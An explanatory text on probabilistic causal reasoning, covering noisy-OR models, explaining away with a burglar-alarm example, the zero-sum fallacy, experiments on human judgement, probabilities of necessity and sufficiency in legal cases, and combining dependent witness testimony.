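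In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, Henrion (2013) compared the noisy-OR formula with the estimates of a plant pathologist who diagnosed root disorders in apple trees. Late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn can make a tree grow late in the season, and the pathologist estimated the probability of late growth for all eight combinations of these causes. Noisy-OR needs only four numbers, a leak of 0.1 and one figure for each cause. For late pruning with a warm autumn, it gives 0.91, compared with the pathologist's estimate of 0.9. For the loss of fine root hairs, an extended version of noisy-OR differed from the pathologist's figures by at most 0.15.

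Noisy-OR gives wrong answers when causes interfere with each other. For example, an earthquake that cuts the power may stop a burglar from setting off the alarm, so the probability of an alarm when both are present needs its own estimate.

### The burglar alarm

*Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes Pearl's best-known example of competing causes. Someone at the office gets a phone call saying that their burglar alarm at home has gone off, which would make most people rush home. They then hear on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm.

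Suppose that the prior probability of a burglary that day is 0.01 and that a burglary sets off the alarm with a strength of 0.9. An earthquake has a prior of 0.02 and a strength of 0.3, and the leak is 0.001. Noisy-OR gives these likelihoods for the alarm:

- neither cause: 1 − 0.999 = 0.001
- burglary only: 1 − 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.9001
- earthquake only: 1 − 0.999 × 0.7 = 0.3007
- both: 1 − 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93007

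The rest of the calculation is the same as for the cellar, with combinations in place of single causes.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of alarm | Product | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 | 0.001 | 0.000970 | 0.0609 |
| Burglary only | 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 | 0.9001 | 0.008821 | 0.5537 |
| Earthquake only | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 | 0.3007 | 0.005954 | 0.3737 |
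| Both | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.93007 | 0.000186 | 0.0117 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.015931 | 1 |

The probability of a burglary is 0.5537 + 0.0117, or 0.565. For an earthquake it is 0.3737 + 0.0117, or 0.385, and for neither it is 0.061. These three figures add up to slightly more than 1 because the first two both include the case where both causes occurred. (Henrion counts the leak as part of each cause's strength, which would make the probability of a burglary 0.566.)

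The radio announcement rules out the two combinations without an earthquake. The probability of a burglary therefore falls from 0.565 to 0.000186 / (0.000186 + 0.005954), or 0.030. This is an example of explaining away, in which finding one cause of an effect lowers the probability of another. If the radio had instead ruled out an earthquake, the probability of a burglary would have risen to 0.901.

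A burglary is still three times as probable as before the alarm. The earthquake alone would have set off the alarm only 30 per cent of the time, so the sound is still some evidence of a burglar. Whether a 3 per cent chance justifies calling the police depends on how bad it would be to miss a burglary compared with making a needless call. The 3 per cent is the chance that a burglary took place, which is different from the chance that the burglar set off the alarm.

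*Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* describes the trouble early artificial intelligence researchers had expressing this reasoning in logic. One rule was that an alarm implies a burglar, and another was that an alarm together with an earthquake implies no burglar. These rules contradict each other when the alarm sounds during an earthquake. Probabilities avoid the contradiction because later evidence can still lower a probability of 0.565.

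The alarm made both causes more probable. Burglary rose from 0.01 to 0.565 and earthquake from 0.02 to 0.385, while the probability of neither fell from 0.970 to 0.061. If exactly one of the two had to have happened, one could become more probable only if the other became less so. Someone who wrongly assumed this would start with 0.33 for a burglary and 0.67 for an earthquake, end with 0.60 and 0.40, and so take the alarm as evidence against an earthquake.

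### When one cause explains away another

If there was no earthquake, the alarm multiplies the odds of a burglary by 0.9001/0.001, or about 900. If there was one, it multiplies them by 0.93007/0.3007, or only about 3. Explaining away happens because the alarm is much weaker evidence of a burglary when something else could easily have set it off. In general, it happens between two independent causes when

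P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only)

In the example, the left side is about 0.0009 and the right side about 0.27. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, show that noisy-OR models always have this pattern when the effect has occurred. It is typical of causes that can substitute for each other. Their own example is an excellent crop, which could come from good weather or from fertiliser in early spring. Learning that the weather was extraordinarily good makes it less likely that the farmer used an effective fertiliser.

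The opposite happens when causes must act together to produce the event. Suppose that a gas leak has a prior of 0.01 and a spark a prior of 0.1. Together they start a fire with probability 0.9, and otherwise a fire starts with probability 0.001. After a fire, the probability of a gas leak is 0.48. Learning that there was a spark raises it to 0.90, because a spark could hardly have started the fire without gas. Learning that there was no spark returns it to 0.01. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, analyse both patterns and identify the property of the interaction that determines which one occurs. Rehder (2011), in *Reasoning with Conjunctive Causes*, shows that people should draw sharply different inferences when causes must all be present than when each can work alone.

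Now suppose the alarm stays silent. Under noisy-OR, silence means that every cause present failed to set it off, and a burglar fails with probability 0.1 whether or not there was an earthquake. Silence therefore divides the odds of a burglary by ten, and the probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. Learning of an earthquake doesn't change it further. Agosta (2013), in *“Conditional Inter-Causally Independent” Node Distributions*, proves that noisy-OR has this property and illustrates it with cats. Paw prints in a house could come from a Persian or a tabby, so finding the Persian makes a tabby less likely. If there are no paw prints, both cats become less likely, but learning whether one is there doesn't change the probability of the other.

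This requires certainty that the effect did not occur. Suppose the owner has to rely on a neighbour, who phones 90 per cent of the time when the alarm sounds and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't, and the neighbour has not phoned. News of an earthquake then raises the probability of a burglary slightly, from 0.0020 to 0.0023, because the earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm sounded and the neighbour did not phone, and an alarm would be evidence of a burglary.

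Causes can also be connected before anyone observes the effect. If looters come out after earthquakes, an earthquake makes a burglary more likely. With the other numbers unchanged, this would cancel the explaining away only if looters broke into about three-quarters of houses after an earthquake. Above that rate, learning of an earthquake would make a burglary more probable, given that the alarm has sounded.

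A third cause that nobody has observed can also reverse the pattern. Druzdzel and Henrion give an example. If the third cause is present, the effect has a probability of 0.99 with both of the other causes, 0.8 with either one and 0.6 with neither. If it is absent, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.2 and 0. The inequality holds in both cases, so the first two causes explain each other away for anyone who knows whether the third is present. But someone who gives the third cause a probability of one half has to average the two cases, which gives 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3. The left side is 0.99 × 0.3, or 0.297, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so finding one of the first two causes now makes the other more probable. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that this reversal cannot happen in a noisy-OR model.

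### The zero-sum fallacy

People often dismiss evidence that is equally likely under either of two causes, but such evidence can make both causes more probable. Norman Fenton, who studies probability in legal cases, gives a medical example in the blog post *New paper shows how and why important evidence is ignored in medicine* (2019). A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of people with a serious disease and for 90 per cent of people with a harmless condition, so it cannot distinguish between the two. Suppose that each affects 5 per cent of people, independently, and that the test is positive for 10 per cent of people who have neither. A positive result then raises the probability of each to about 25 per cent. If a second test confirms the harmless condition, the probability of the disease falls back to about 5.5 per cent.

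Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2019) named this mistake in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* and studied it in three experiments. They argue that people assume evidence for one cause must count against the other, and so treat evidence that supports both equally as supporting neither. That would be correct if exactly one of the causes were true, as in the cellar example, where the puddle left every probability unchanged.

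In the first of the experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, 49 people judged four scenarios. In one, a chemical test had a 94 per cent chance of coming back positive if a woman called Ann had handled explosives, and the same chance if she had handled a deck of cards, as she claimed. People who saw positive results correctly said in 40 per cent of trials that these supported the claim, and in a similar share they said that they could not tell. People who saw negative results, which counted against both causes, were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

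In the second experiment, 193 people considered a case in which an athlete might have taken steroids or unknowingly drunk something that gives the same test result. Telling them that the athlete might have done neither improved their answers only slightly. Those who said they could not tell were as confident as those who answered correctly, so they don't seem to have been unsure how to read the test. In the third experiment, with 201 people, stating the false-positive rate made no meaningful difference, but saying whether both causes could be true helped a little.

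George and Madsen (2023), in *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision*, failed to replicate the first experiment in a sample of 16 people, but found the fallacy in groups of 53 and 101 using different scenarios. The failed replication is weak evidence against the other two results because its sample was so small. Lagnado (2021), in *Competing Causes*, reports that both legal experts and lay people make the mistake.

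In a blog post, Fenton finds the same reasoning in a British murder case. In 2001 a court convicted Barry George of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. The main evidence was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. In 2007 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, concluding that the particle could just as easily have come from poor police handling of the coat as from George firing the gun. He went free after a retrial. Fenton points out that both explanations could be true, or neither, so the particle may still have been weak evidence against George.

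The court's decision may still have been right, because evidence with two equally good explanations can be nearly worthless if one of them is common. In the medical example, if 90 per cent of people had the harmless condition, a positive test would raise the probability of the disease only from 5 to about 6 per cent. If the particle was just as likely to be there whether or not George had fired a gun, it was not evidence at all. But it is a mistake to conclude that it was not evidence merely because two explanations predict it equally well.

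The fallacy can work against the prosecution or the defence. Fenton describes cases in which DNA from a crime scene did not match the defendant, and prosecutors dismissed the result because a failure to collect a proper sample would explain it equally well. The mismatch was still some evidence that the defendant had not been there.

The same habit affects which evidence people look for. Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2019), in *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection*, asked 178 people to choose between two tests for a suspected cause. Only one of the tests could also be positive because of a second cause. People chose the test with a single possible cause 54 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise said the tests were equally good.

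In one version, each cause had a prior probability of 0.1. The shared test was positive 80 per cent of the time with either cause alone and 1 per cent of the time with neither. The other test was positive 80 per cent of the time with the suspected cause and 20 per cent of the time without it. A positive result on the shared test raised the probability of the suspected cause to about 0.50, while a positive result on the other raised it to 0.31. Because the rival cause was rare, it produced fewer false positives on the shared test than unexplained factors produced on the other.

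People did not adjust their choices much when the rival cause became common. When both causes had a prior of 0.5, the single-cause test was the better choice in 96 per cent of cases, according to models built from the participants' own estimates of the priors, but participants chose it in only 59 per cent. They seem to have leaned towards the simpler test without working out how often the rival cause would mislead them.

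### How much people explain away

Most experiments find that people explain away too little. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, tried to make the task as clear as possible. They analysed answers from 197 people about coins tossed in separate rooms and a light bulb that came on if at least one coin landed heads. For 51 of them, there were two coins, each with a 50 per cent chance of heads. When the bulb is on, each coin has a two-thirds chance of having landed heads. Learning that the other coin landed heads should lower that chance by 17 percentage points, to one half. Instead, the average answer rose by 1.2 points for one coin and fell by 0.8 for the other.

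Another 47 people had one coin with a 20 per cent chance of heads and one with a 10 per cent chance. The correct falls were 51 and 26 points, but the average answers fell by 13.9 and 11.3. Some of the error arose because many people given low chances confused heads with tails. But even when the bulb was on and the other coin had landed tails, which makes heads certain, the average answers were only 77 per cent for the even coins and 78 per cent for the 10 per cent coin.

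Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that many participants understood the question differently. In the group with even coins, 76 per cent stayed at the original 50 per cent whatever they learned. They may have thought the question was about the coin's tendency to land heads, which a light bulb cannot change, and 50 per cent is a reasonable answer to that question. The Bayesian answer is about whether the coin landed heads on this occasion.

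This cannot account for all the errors. Some people given the low chances correctly said that the lit bulb made heads more probable, but then answered 50 per cent for each coin, or 66 per cent for one and 33 per cent for the other. The right answers are 71 and 36 per cent. Their answers add up to about 100 per cent, as they would if exactly one coin had landed heads. This looks like the zero-sum mistake again.

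The correct change can also be too small for people to notice. Cruz and colleagues told 37 people about three types of mosquito that carry an invented disease, Ling fever. In the scenario, a person had a 70 per cent chance of being bitten by an infected mosquito of each type. A Reb bite caused fever 90 per cent of the time, a Mar bite 50 per cent and a Murb bite 10 per cent, and nothing else caused it. The participants learned that someone had the fever and whether one type had bitten them. They then said whether this made a bite from another type more likely, less likely or neither.

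A Mar bite lowered the probability of a Reb bite only from 0.85 to 0.81, because Reb bites were already so common. In such questions the correct fall averaged 3.9 percentage points, and about 35 per cent of answers were right, no better than guessing among the three options. When there was no bite of one type, the probability of the other rose by an average of 16 percentage points, and about 66 per cent of answers were right.

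Explaining away may therefore have looked harder only because the changes were smaller. One comparison supports this. People with the fever usually had a purple rash. When someone had no rash and no bite of one type, the correct change was again 3.9 points, and participants again did no better than chance. But small changes do not explain the coin results, where participants missed falls of 17 and 51 points.

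The mosquito experiment also tested how people reason when the effect is absent. If someone definitely had no fever, learning that they had one bite should not change the probability of another, and about half of the answers were correct. People did worst when asked about someone who had a bite but no rash. The bite makes it more likely that the person has the fever without showing the rash, so another bite becomes slightly more probable. Only about 7 per cent of answers were right, and most people said that another bite was less probable. Cruz and colleagues compare this to the trouble people have with double negatives.

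Weak explaining away can also be correct if a person doubts that the known cause was enough to produce the effect. *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013) reports that in 1995 the psychologists Michael Morris and Richard Larrick criticized earlier experimenters for assuming that their subjects thought one cause was sufficient. In the alarm example, the probability of a burglary would return to exactly 0.01 if the earthquake had a strength of 1, but would be 0.15 if its strength were only 0.05. An experimenter who assumed a strength of 1 would wrongly mark down someone who believed it was 0.05.

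Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off in described versus experienced causal learning scenarios*, blame a different habit, which they call the rich-get-richer principle. People tend to assume that connected things occur together, so the presence of one cause makes everything connected to it seem more likely, including the other causes. This works against explaining away. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021) report in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* that Rehder and Waldmann found people reason more accurately about situations they have experienced than about ones they have only read about.

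Shengelia and Lagnado used a more realistic case, based on parents in England who were accused of harming their baby until doctors traced the symptoms to a rare blood disorder. In the first experiment, 127 people read that among children admitted with bleeding in the mouth, 1 in 100 had been abused and 1 in 1,000 had the disorder. They then learned of bruises, a radiologist's report of fractures, a positive test for the disorder, and a second radiologist who saw no fractures. After each step they estimated how probable each cause was. They generally revised their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Part of the error came from differences in how they thought the evidence and the causes were connected.

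### Causes that people leave out

In 2010, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported that people also neglect other possible causes when they judge how likely a cause is to produce an effect, but consider them when they reason from the effect back to the cause. They ran one study with medical professionals and two with undergraduates.

In the mosquito example, a Mar bite on its own causes fever 50 per cent of the time, but the chance of fever after a Mar bite is 83 per cent because the person has probably had other bites too. The strength of a cause correctly predicts the chance of its effect only if no other cause is likely to be present.

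People can reason better from an event back to its cause when the alternative causes are clearly described. In a standard problem, people estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. They often guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) cites a 2007 finding by Krynski and Tenenbaum that people make this mistake less often when told that harmless cysts cause the false positives. The cysts give people a specific cause to weigh against cancer, which is harder to overlook than a bare false-positive rate.

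People also tend to prefer an explanation with one cause to an explanation with two, and they are often right. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, describe an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults. Worn gears would make it run slow, and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours. Suppose the three defects are independent, always produce their effects, and each have a prior of 0.2. The plugs alone then have a prior of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.128. The other two defects without the plugs have a prior of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.032, so the simpler explanation is four times as probable.

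If each defect has a prior of 0.8, the order reverses, because having only one defect is unusual when defects are so common. The plugs alone now have a prior of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.032, and the other two defects without the plugs have 0.128. In three studies with 982 people in total, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used cases like this and stated which causes were absent. Participants tended to ignore the absences, which can lead them to prefer the simpler explanation even when it is less probable.

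Ignoring the absences answers a different question, which can be a sensible one. When a clock shows both faults, the probability that its plugs are misplaced, with or without other defects, is 0.86, and the probability that it has both worn gears and a winding malfunction is 0.69. A repairer might reasonably check the plugs first. But more than half of such clocks have all three defects, so fixing only the plugs would usually leave the clock broken.

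## Which of the causes present produced the event

A burglar can break in on the day of an earthquake and have nothing to do with the alarm going off. A cause that was present may not have produced the effect, and a court or an insurer usually wants to know whether it did.

Suppose the owner comes home to a ringing alarm, cracked plaster and a burglar in the kitchen, so the burglary and the earthquake are both certain. With the same strengths as before (0.9 for the burglar, 0.3 for the earthquake and 0.001 for the leak), the alarm had a 0.93007 probability of ringing. A burglar's entry triggers the alarm 90 per cent of the time, and the alarm always rings when triggered, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9/0.93007, or 0.968, that the burglar triggered it this time.

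The alarm would have stayed silent without the burglar only if the burglar triggered it and the earthquake and the leak both failed to. The probability of this, given that the alarm sounded, is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.999 / 0.93007, or 0.677. This is 0.291 lower than the probability that the burglar triggered the alarm, and the difference is the probability that the burglar and something else both triggered it. For the earthquake, the probability that it triggered the alarm is 0.323, and the probability that the alarm would have stayed silent without it is 0.032.

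An owner who is still at the office and knows only about the alarm and the earthquake has to multiply the burglar's figures by 0.030, the probability that there was a burglary at all. The probability that a burglar triggered the alarm is then just under 0.03, and the probability that there was a burglar without whom it would have stayed silent is about 0.02.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined two quantities for these questions in 1999, and Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), worked out how much we can learn about them from data. The probability of necessity is the probability that an event would not have happened without a given cause, when both occurred. The burglar's 0.677 is a probability of necessity. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the cause would have produced the event if it had been present, when neither occurred.

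The burglar's probability of sufficiency is the chance that a burglar would have set off the alarm in a case where there was an earthquake but no burglar, and the alarm stayed silent. That chance is 0.9, the burglar's strength in the noisy-OR model. Tian and Pearl point out that, under suitable assumptions, the probability of sufficiency also matches what the psychologist Patricia Cheng calls causal power, the effect of a cause when all other causes are absent.

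Nobody can observe the same night with and without a burglar. The alarm example gave exact answers only because noisy-OR specifies how the causes combine. Someone who knows only how often alarms ring with and without burglars can usually find only a range for the probability that a burglar who was present set off the alarm.

### What figures for risk can establish

Suppose that 3 per cent of people exposed to a chemical develop an illness, compared with 1 per cent of unexposed people. Among 100,000 exposed people, 3,000 fall ill. If there is no confounding, meaning that the exposed people would have had the same risk as unexposed people had they avoided the chemical, 1,000 of the 100,000 would have fallen ill without it.

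If the chemical never prevents the illness, the 1,000 people who would have fallen ill without it are among the 3,000 who fell ill with it, and the other 2,000 would have stayed well without it. The probability of necessity is then 2,000/3,000, or 0.667. But the chemical might protect some people and harm others. In the extreme case, it protects all 1,000 who would otherwise have fallen ill and causes the illness in 3,000 different people, so the probability of necessity is 1. In both cases, the risk is 3 per cent with the chemical and 1 per cent without it.

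With r₁ for the risk among the exposed and r₀ for the risk among the unexposed, the bounds without confounding are

max(0, 1 − r₀/r₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − r₀)/r₁)

Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires more data or stronger assumptions. When the exposure raises the risk and never prevents the effect, the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. Epidemiologists call that figure the excess risk ratio, and climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather.

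Sufficiency is far lower in this example, between 0.020 and 0.030. An exposed person who fell ill would probably have stayed well without the chemical, but exposure would have made very few of the healthy unexposed people ill.

The alarm has bounds of this kind too. During an earthquake it rings with probability 0.93007 if there is a burglar and 0.3007 if there isn't, which puts the burglar's probability of necessity between 0.677 and 0.752. Values above 0.677 are possible only if some burglars silence an alarm that the earthquake would have set off, perhaps by cutting a wire, and noisy-OR assumes this never happens.

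Confounding can make the simple formula badly wrong. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a painkiller that may have killed a patient. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die when given the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. The excess risk ratio is only 0.125, which supports the manufacturer's defense. But when patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and the death rates are 2 in 1,000 among those who take it and 28 in 1,000 among those who don't.

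In a group of 2,000 patients, half of whom would choose the drug, the experiment implies that 28 would die if nobody took it. The 1,000 who avoid the drug account for all 28. So none of the patients who choose it would have died without it, and the drug made the difference in both of the deaths among them. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, whether or not the drug sometimes saves lives. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to get this result, which is sensitive to small changes in them. If the experimental death rate without the drug were 14.5 in 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound on the probability would fall to 0.5.

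The same data can be used to assess the risk for a patient who has survived without the drug and is thinking of taking it. That risk is the probability of sufficiency, which is between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, and is 0.2 per cent if the drug never prevents a death. Neither the 0.2 per cent risk among patients who chose the drug nor the 1.6 per cent risk in the experiment measures it, because having avoided the drug and survived is evidence about how this patient would react to it.

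### Narrowing the range

Dividing people into groups can narrow the bounds. Suppose that the exposed and unexposed populations are each half men and half women. The chemical raises men's risk from 0.5 to 5.5 per cent but lowers women's from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. The overall risks are still 3 and 1 per cent, but the lower bound is now 0.909 for men who fall ill and zero for women who do. Most of the exposed people who fall ill are men, so the overall lower bound rises from 0.667 to 0.833.

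*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a proof by Dawid and Musio that dividing people into groups raises the overall lower bound on the probability of causation only if the exposure increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others. Without confounding, the upper bound stays at 1 in any group where the risks with and without exposure add up to less than 100 per cent, as they do for any rare illness.

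Combining experiments with observational data can give narrower ranges than experiments alone. Deja describes an example from Mueller and colleagues, in which a health authority is short of vaccine and wants to know what share of each age group would survive with it and die without it. Based on experiments alone, the share is between 20 and 57 per cent for older patients and between 10 and 55 per cent for younger ones. Observational data could narrow these ranges to 20–40 per cent for older patients and 40–55 per cent for younger ones, which would give younger patients priority.

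Dividing people by many characteristics at once soon leaves too few in each group. In a simulation that Deja cites, 15 yes-or-no characteristics gave 32,768 combinations. Even with ten million records, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both the experimental and observational data. Deja's method instead learns a few broad groups that keep most of the relevant information. It needs a study that assigns a treatment to some people at random and lets the others choose. In simulations with 1,500 people of three underlying types, the method achieved 80 to 85 per cent of the narrowing possible with the full set of characteristics.

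Knowing how a cause works can also narrow the range. Even an incomplete causal diagram rules out some of the ways people might respond, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2026) use people's characteristics and the steps between cause and effect to derive tighter bounds for causes and effects with more than two possible values, such as the dose of a drug.

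### Doubled risk in court

In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If an exposure more than doubles the risk and there is no confounding, r₀/r₁ is below one half and the probability of necessity is above 0.5. An American court applied this doubling rule in 1982 in *Cook v. United States*, a case about Guillain–Barré syndrome after swine flu vaccination. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes the decision.

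Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because a doubled risk guarantees a probability of at least one half that the exposure caused the illness, but a smaller increase doesn't show that the probability is below one half. If an exposure multiplies the risk by 1.9, that probability is at least 0.47 and can be as high as 1. A court that requires doubling in effect assumes that the exposure never prevents the illness.

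The UK Supreme Court considered the rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after working in a factory where her employer wrongfully exposed her to small amounts of the dust. The trial judge found that this exposure had raised her risk by 18 per cent, from 24 to 28.39 in a million, and dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. Her estate won on appeal because English law has a special rule for mesothelioma, which requires only that the employer materially increased the risk.

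Lord Phillips, the court's president, accepted that doubling could help settle cases about other diseases with alternative causes. But he called a risk only just over double "a tenuous basis" for identifying the biological cause, because the margin is so fine and the data may be unreliable. A further problem with mesothelioma was that later asbestos exposure may add to damage that earlier exposure began, so the relative sizes of the exposures do not show which of them contributed. He also cited a 1997 Texas decision that found a rational basis for the doubling rule but declined to make it a decisive test.

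Phillips discussed an American judge's example in which a taxi of unknown colour knocks someone down in a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. Putting the probability that the taxi was blue at 75 per cent assumes that every taxi is equally likely to hit someone. The accident records of the blue and yellow firms would be better evidence. Likewise, a risk ratio from a large study applies to a particular patient only if the patient resembles the people in the study in the ways that matter.

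### Cases that an exposure hastened

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) object that risk figures count only excess cases, those that would not have occurred by a certain date without the exposure. Even with better data, the figures would leave out people who would have fallen ill by that date anyway but fell ill sooner because of the exposure.

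Suppose 24 soldiers develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test, when 18 cases would have occurred without it. The radiation might have caused mutations in six men and had no effect on the others. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years, so that six cases that would have come after the 20-year limit came before it. Either way, there are six excess cases, a quarter of the total. But the radiation harmed six men under the first possibility and all 24 under the second. A larger study would find the same ratio, so it could not distinguish between the two. The risk has risen by only a third, so under the doubling rule all 24 would lose in court.

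The two figures can differ even more. In the nineteenth century, rabies killed almost everyone who developed symptoms, yet it caused no excess deaths over 120 years, because all its victims would have died by then anyway.

The probability of necessity depends on how we describe the event. For "leukaemia within 20 years" it is 0.25 in both stories, but for "leukaemia by the date it appeared" it is 1 in the second story. The description that includes the date better fits a claim for lost years of health, but calculating the probability for it requires strong assumptions about the biology. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, writes that experts so often present the excess fraction as the probability of causation that the mistake has entered legal precedents and legislation.

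A reply on Schachtman Law, a lawyer's website, concedes that such objections could be true but puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim. That is a defensible rule for deciding who should lose when evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the exposure probably played no part.

Counting every hastened case gives a death hastened by a day the same weight as one hastened by 50 years. Greenland and Robins suggest that the average years of life lost is often a better measure, and researchers can estimate it with ordinary methods if they have a good comparison group.

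Compensation is hard to divide among causes because their probabilities of necessity need not add up to 1. If a fire needs both gas and a spark, each is almost certain to have been necessary. Asbestos and smoking together cause some lung cancers that neither would have caused alone, so their probabilities add up to more than 1. If each responsible party paid a share of the loss equal to its probability, a patient could receive more than the total loss.

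### When one cause acts before another

Greenland and Robins also describe a soldier killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, but he might have died that day even without it. Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause produces an effect before a second cause can, though the second would have produced it anyway.

If we describe the event as his death at that exact moment, the bullet was necessary for it, but too many other things also count as causes. A gust of wind that delayed the bullet by a hundredth of a second would also have been necessary for his death at that moment, and few people would say that the gust killed him.

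Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a different solution, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) explains with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so the probability of necessity for her throw is zero. The Halpern–Pearl definition, however, lets us hold fixed something that actually happened while imagining the cause removed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause in the same way, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, and it didn't.

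The order of events matters for the burglar too. If the burglar came before the earthquake, the probability that the burglar started the ringing is 0.968. If the earthquake came first, the burglar started it only if the earthquake had failed to, and the probability falls to 0.677. Noisy-OR includes no information about timing, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. Tian and Pearl accept that necessity and sufficiency are too crude when a cause works through several stages.

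Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example in which asking what would have happened otherwise identifies no cause. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her, and if her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her for being a woman. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and change her sex, she gets the loan, so the bank rejected her because she was a woman.

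Halpern and Pearl's definition gives a yes or no answer, and finding the right fact to hold fixed can take a very long search. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many choices of what to hold fixed, which gives each cause a score. Someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump can then score higher than someone whose match lights the tail of a passing squirrel that runs to the pump. In their tests, the scores agreed with Halpern's definition in all ten comparisons. However, the analyst needs a full causal model and has to decide how much weight to give each choice.

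### How people choose a cause

To explain an event, people have to work out what happened and then decide which of the contributing causes to mention. After a crash on an icy Canadian road, for example, they may blame the drunk driver and not the ice, although both contributed. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025) studied the two tasks together in an experiment with 284 people.

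In one of their stories, a contestant on a cookery show could win by finishing either a main course or a dessert that the judges liked. Participants saw which dishes the contestant had finished and whether the contestant had won, but not which dishes the judges had liked. They then chose one event as the explanation. The story has the same structure as a noisy-OR model without a leak. If the judges had a 70 per cent chance of liking one dish and a 50 per cent chance of liking the other, a win by a contestant who finished both raises those probabilities to 82 and 59 per cent.

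Participants' choices suggested that they made roughly sound inferences about the hidden events. A model that didn't use the outcome to infer those events fitted the choices worse than the full model. The full model also assumed that people prefer the causes on which the outcome depends most across imagined alternatives. The fit improved when that assumption was removed, so that the model had people favour whichever contributing cause probably occurred. In the alarm example, that is closer to asking whether the burglar triggered the alarm than whether it would have stayed silent without the burglar.

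The simpler model doesn't capture people's tendency to choose the rarer of two observed causes when everything needed for the outcome seemed to be in place. People also chose hidden events over observed ones 61.2 per cent of the time, more often than the full model predicted. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may want to save their listeners the work of inferring what happened. Alternatively, the hidden event may be more informative. Anyone who hears that the judges liked the dessert can tell that the contestant finished it, but hearing that the contestant finished it doesn't reveal whether the judges liked it.

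## Weighing evidence that shares sources or was selected

Two pressure gauges that both read low are better evidence of a leaking boiler than one, unless they take their readings from the same sensor. In that case the second gauge only repeats the first. To combine two findings correctly, we have to ask how strong the second is once we know the first:

combined ratio = ratio for the first finding × ratio for the second, given the first

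If the findings are independent under each hypothesis, the first makes no difference to the second, and we can multiply their separate likelihood ratios.

Suppose a parcel goes missing from an office of 100 people, any of whom could have taken it. The prior odds that a particular clerk did are 1 to 99. Two colleagues each say they saw the clerk carry it out. Each would say this with probability 0.9 if the clerk took the parcel and 0.1 if somebody else did, so each statement has a likelihood ratio of 9.

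If the colleagues are independent, the combined ratio is 81, and the odds become 81 to 99, a probability of 0.45. If the second colleague repeats whatever the first says, the second statement would follow the first whether or not the clerk is guilty, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.083, as with one witness.

Often nobody knows whether one witness copied the other. The likelihoods should then be averaged over the two possibilities. Suppose the chance of copying is 0.5. If the clerk is guilty, both colleagues accuse them with probability 0.81 when independent and 0.9 when copying, for an average of 0.855. If the clerk is innocent, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1, for an average of 0.055. The combined ratio is 0.855/0.055, or 15.5, and the probability of guilt is 0.136. Averaging the ratios of 81 and 9 instead would wrongly give a probability of 0.31.

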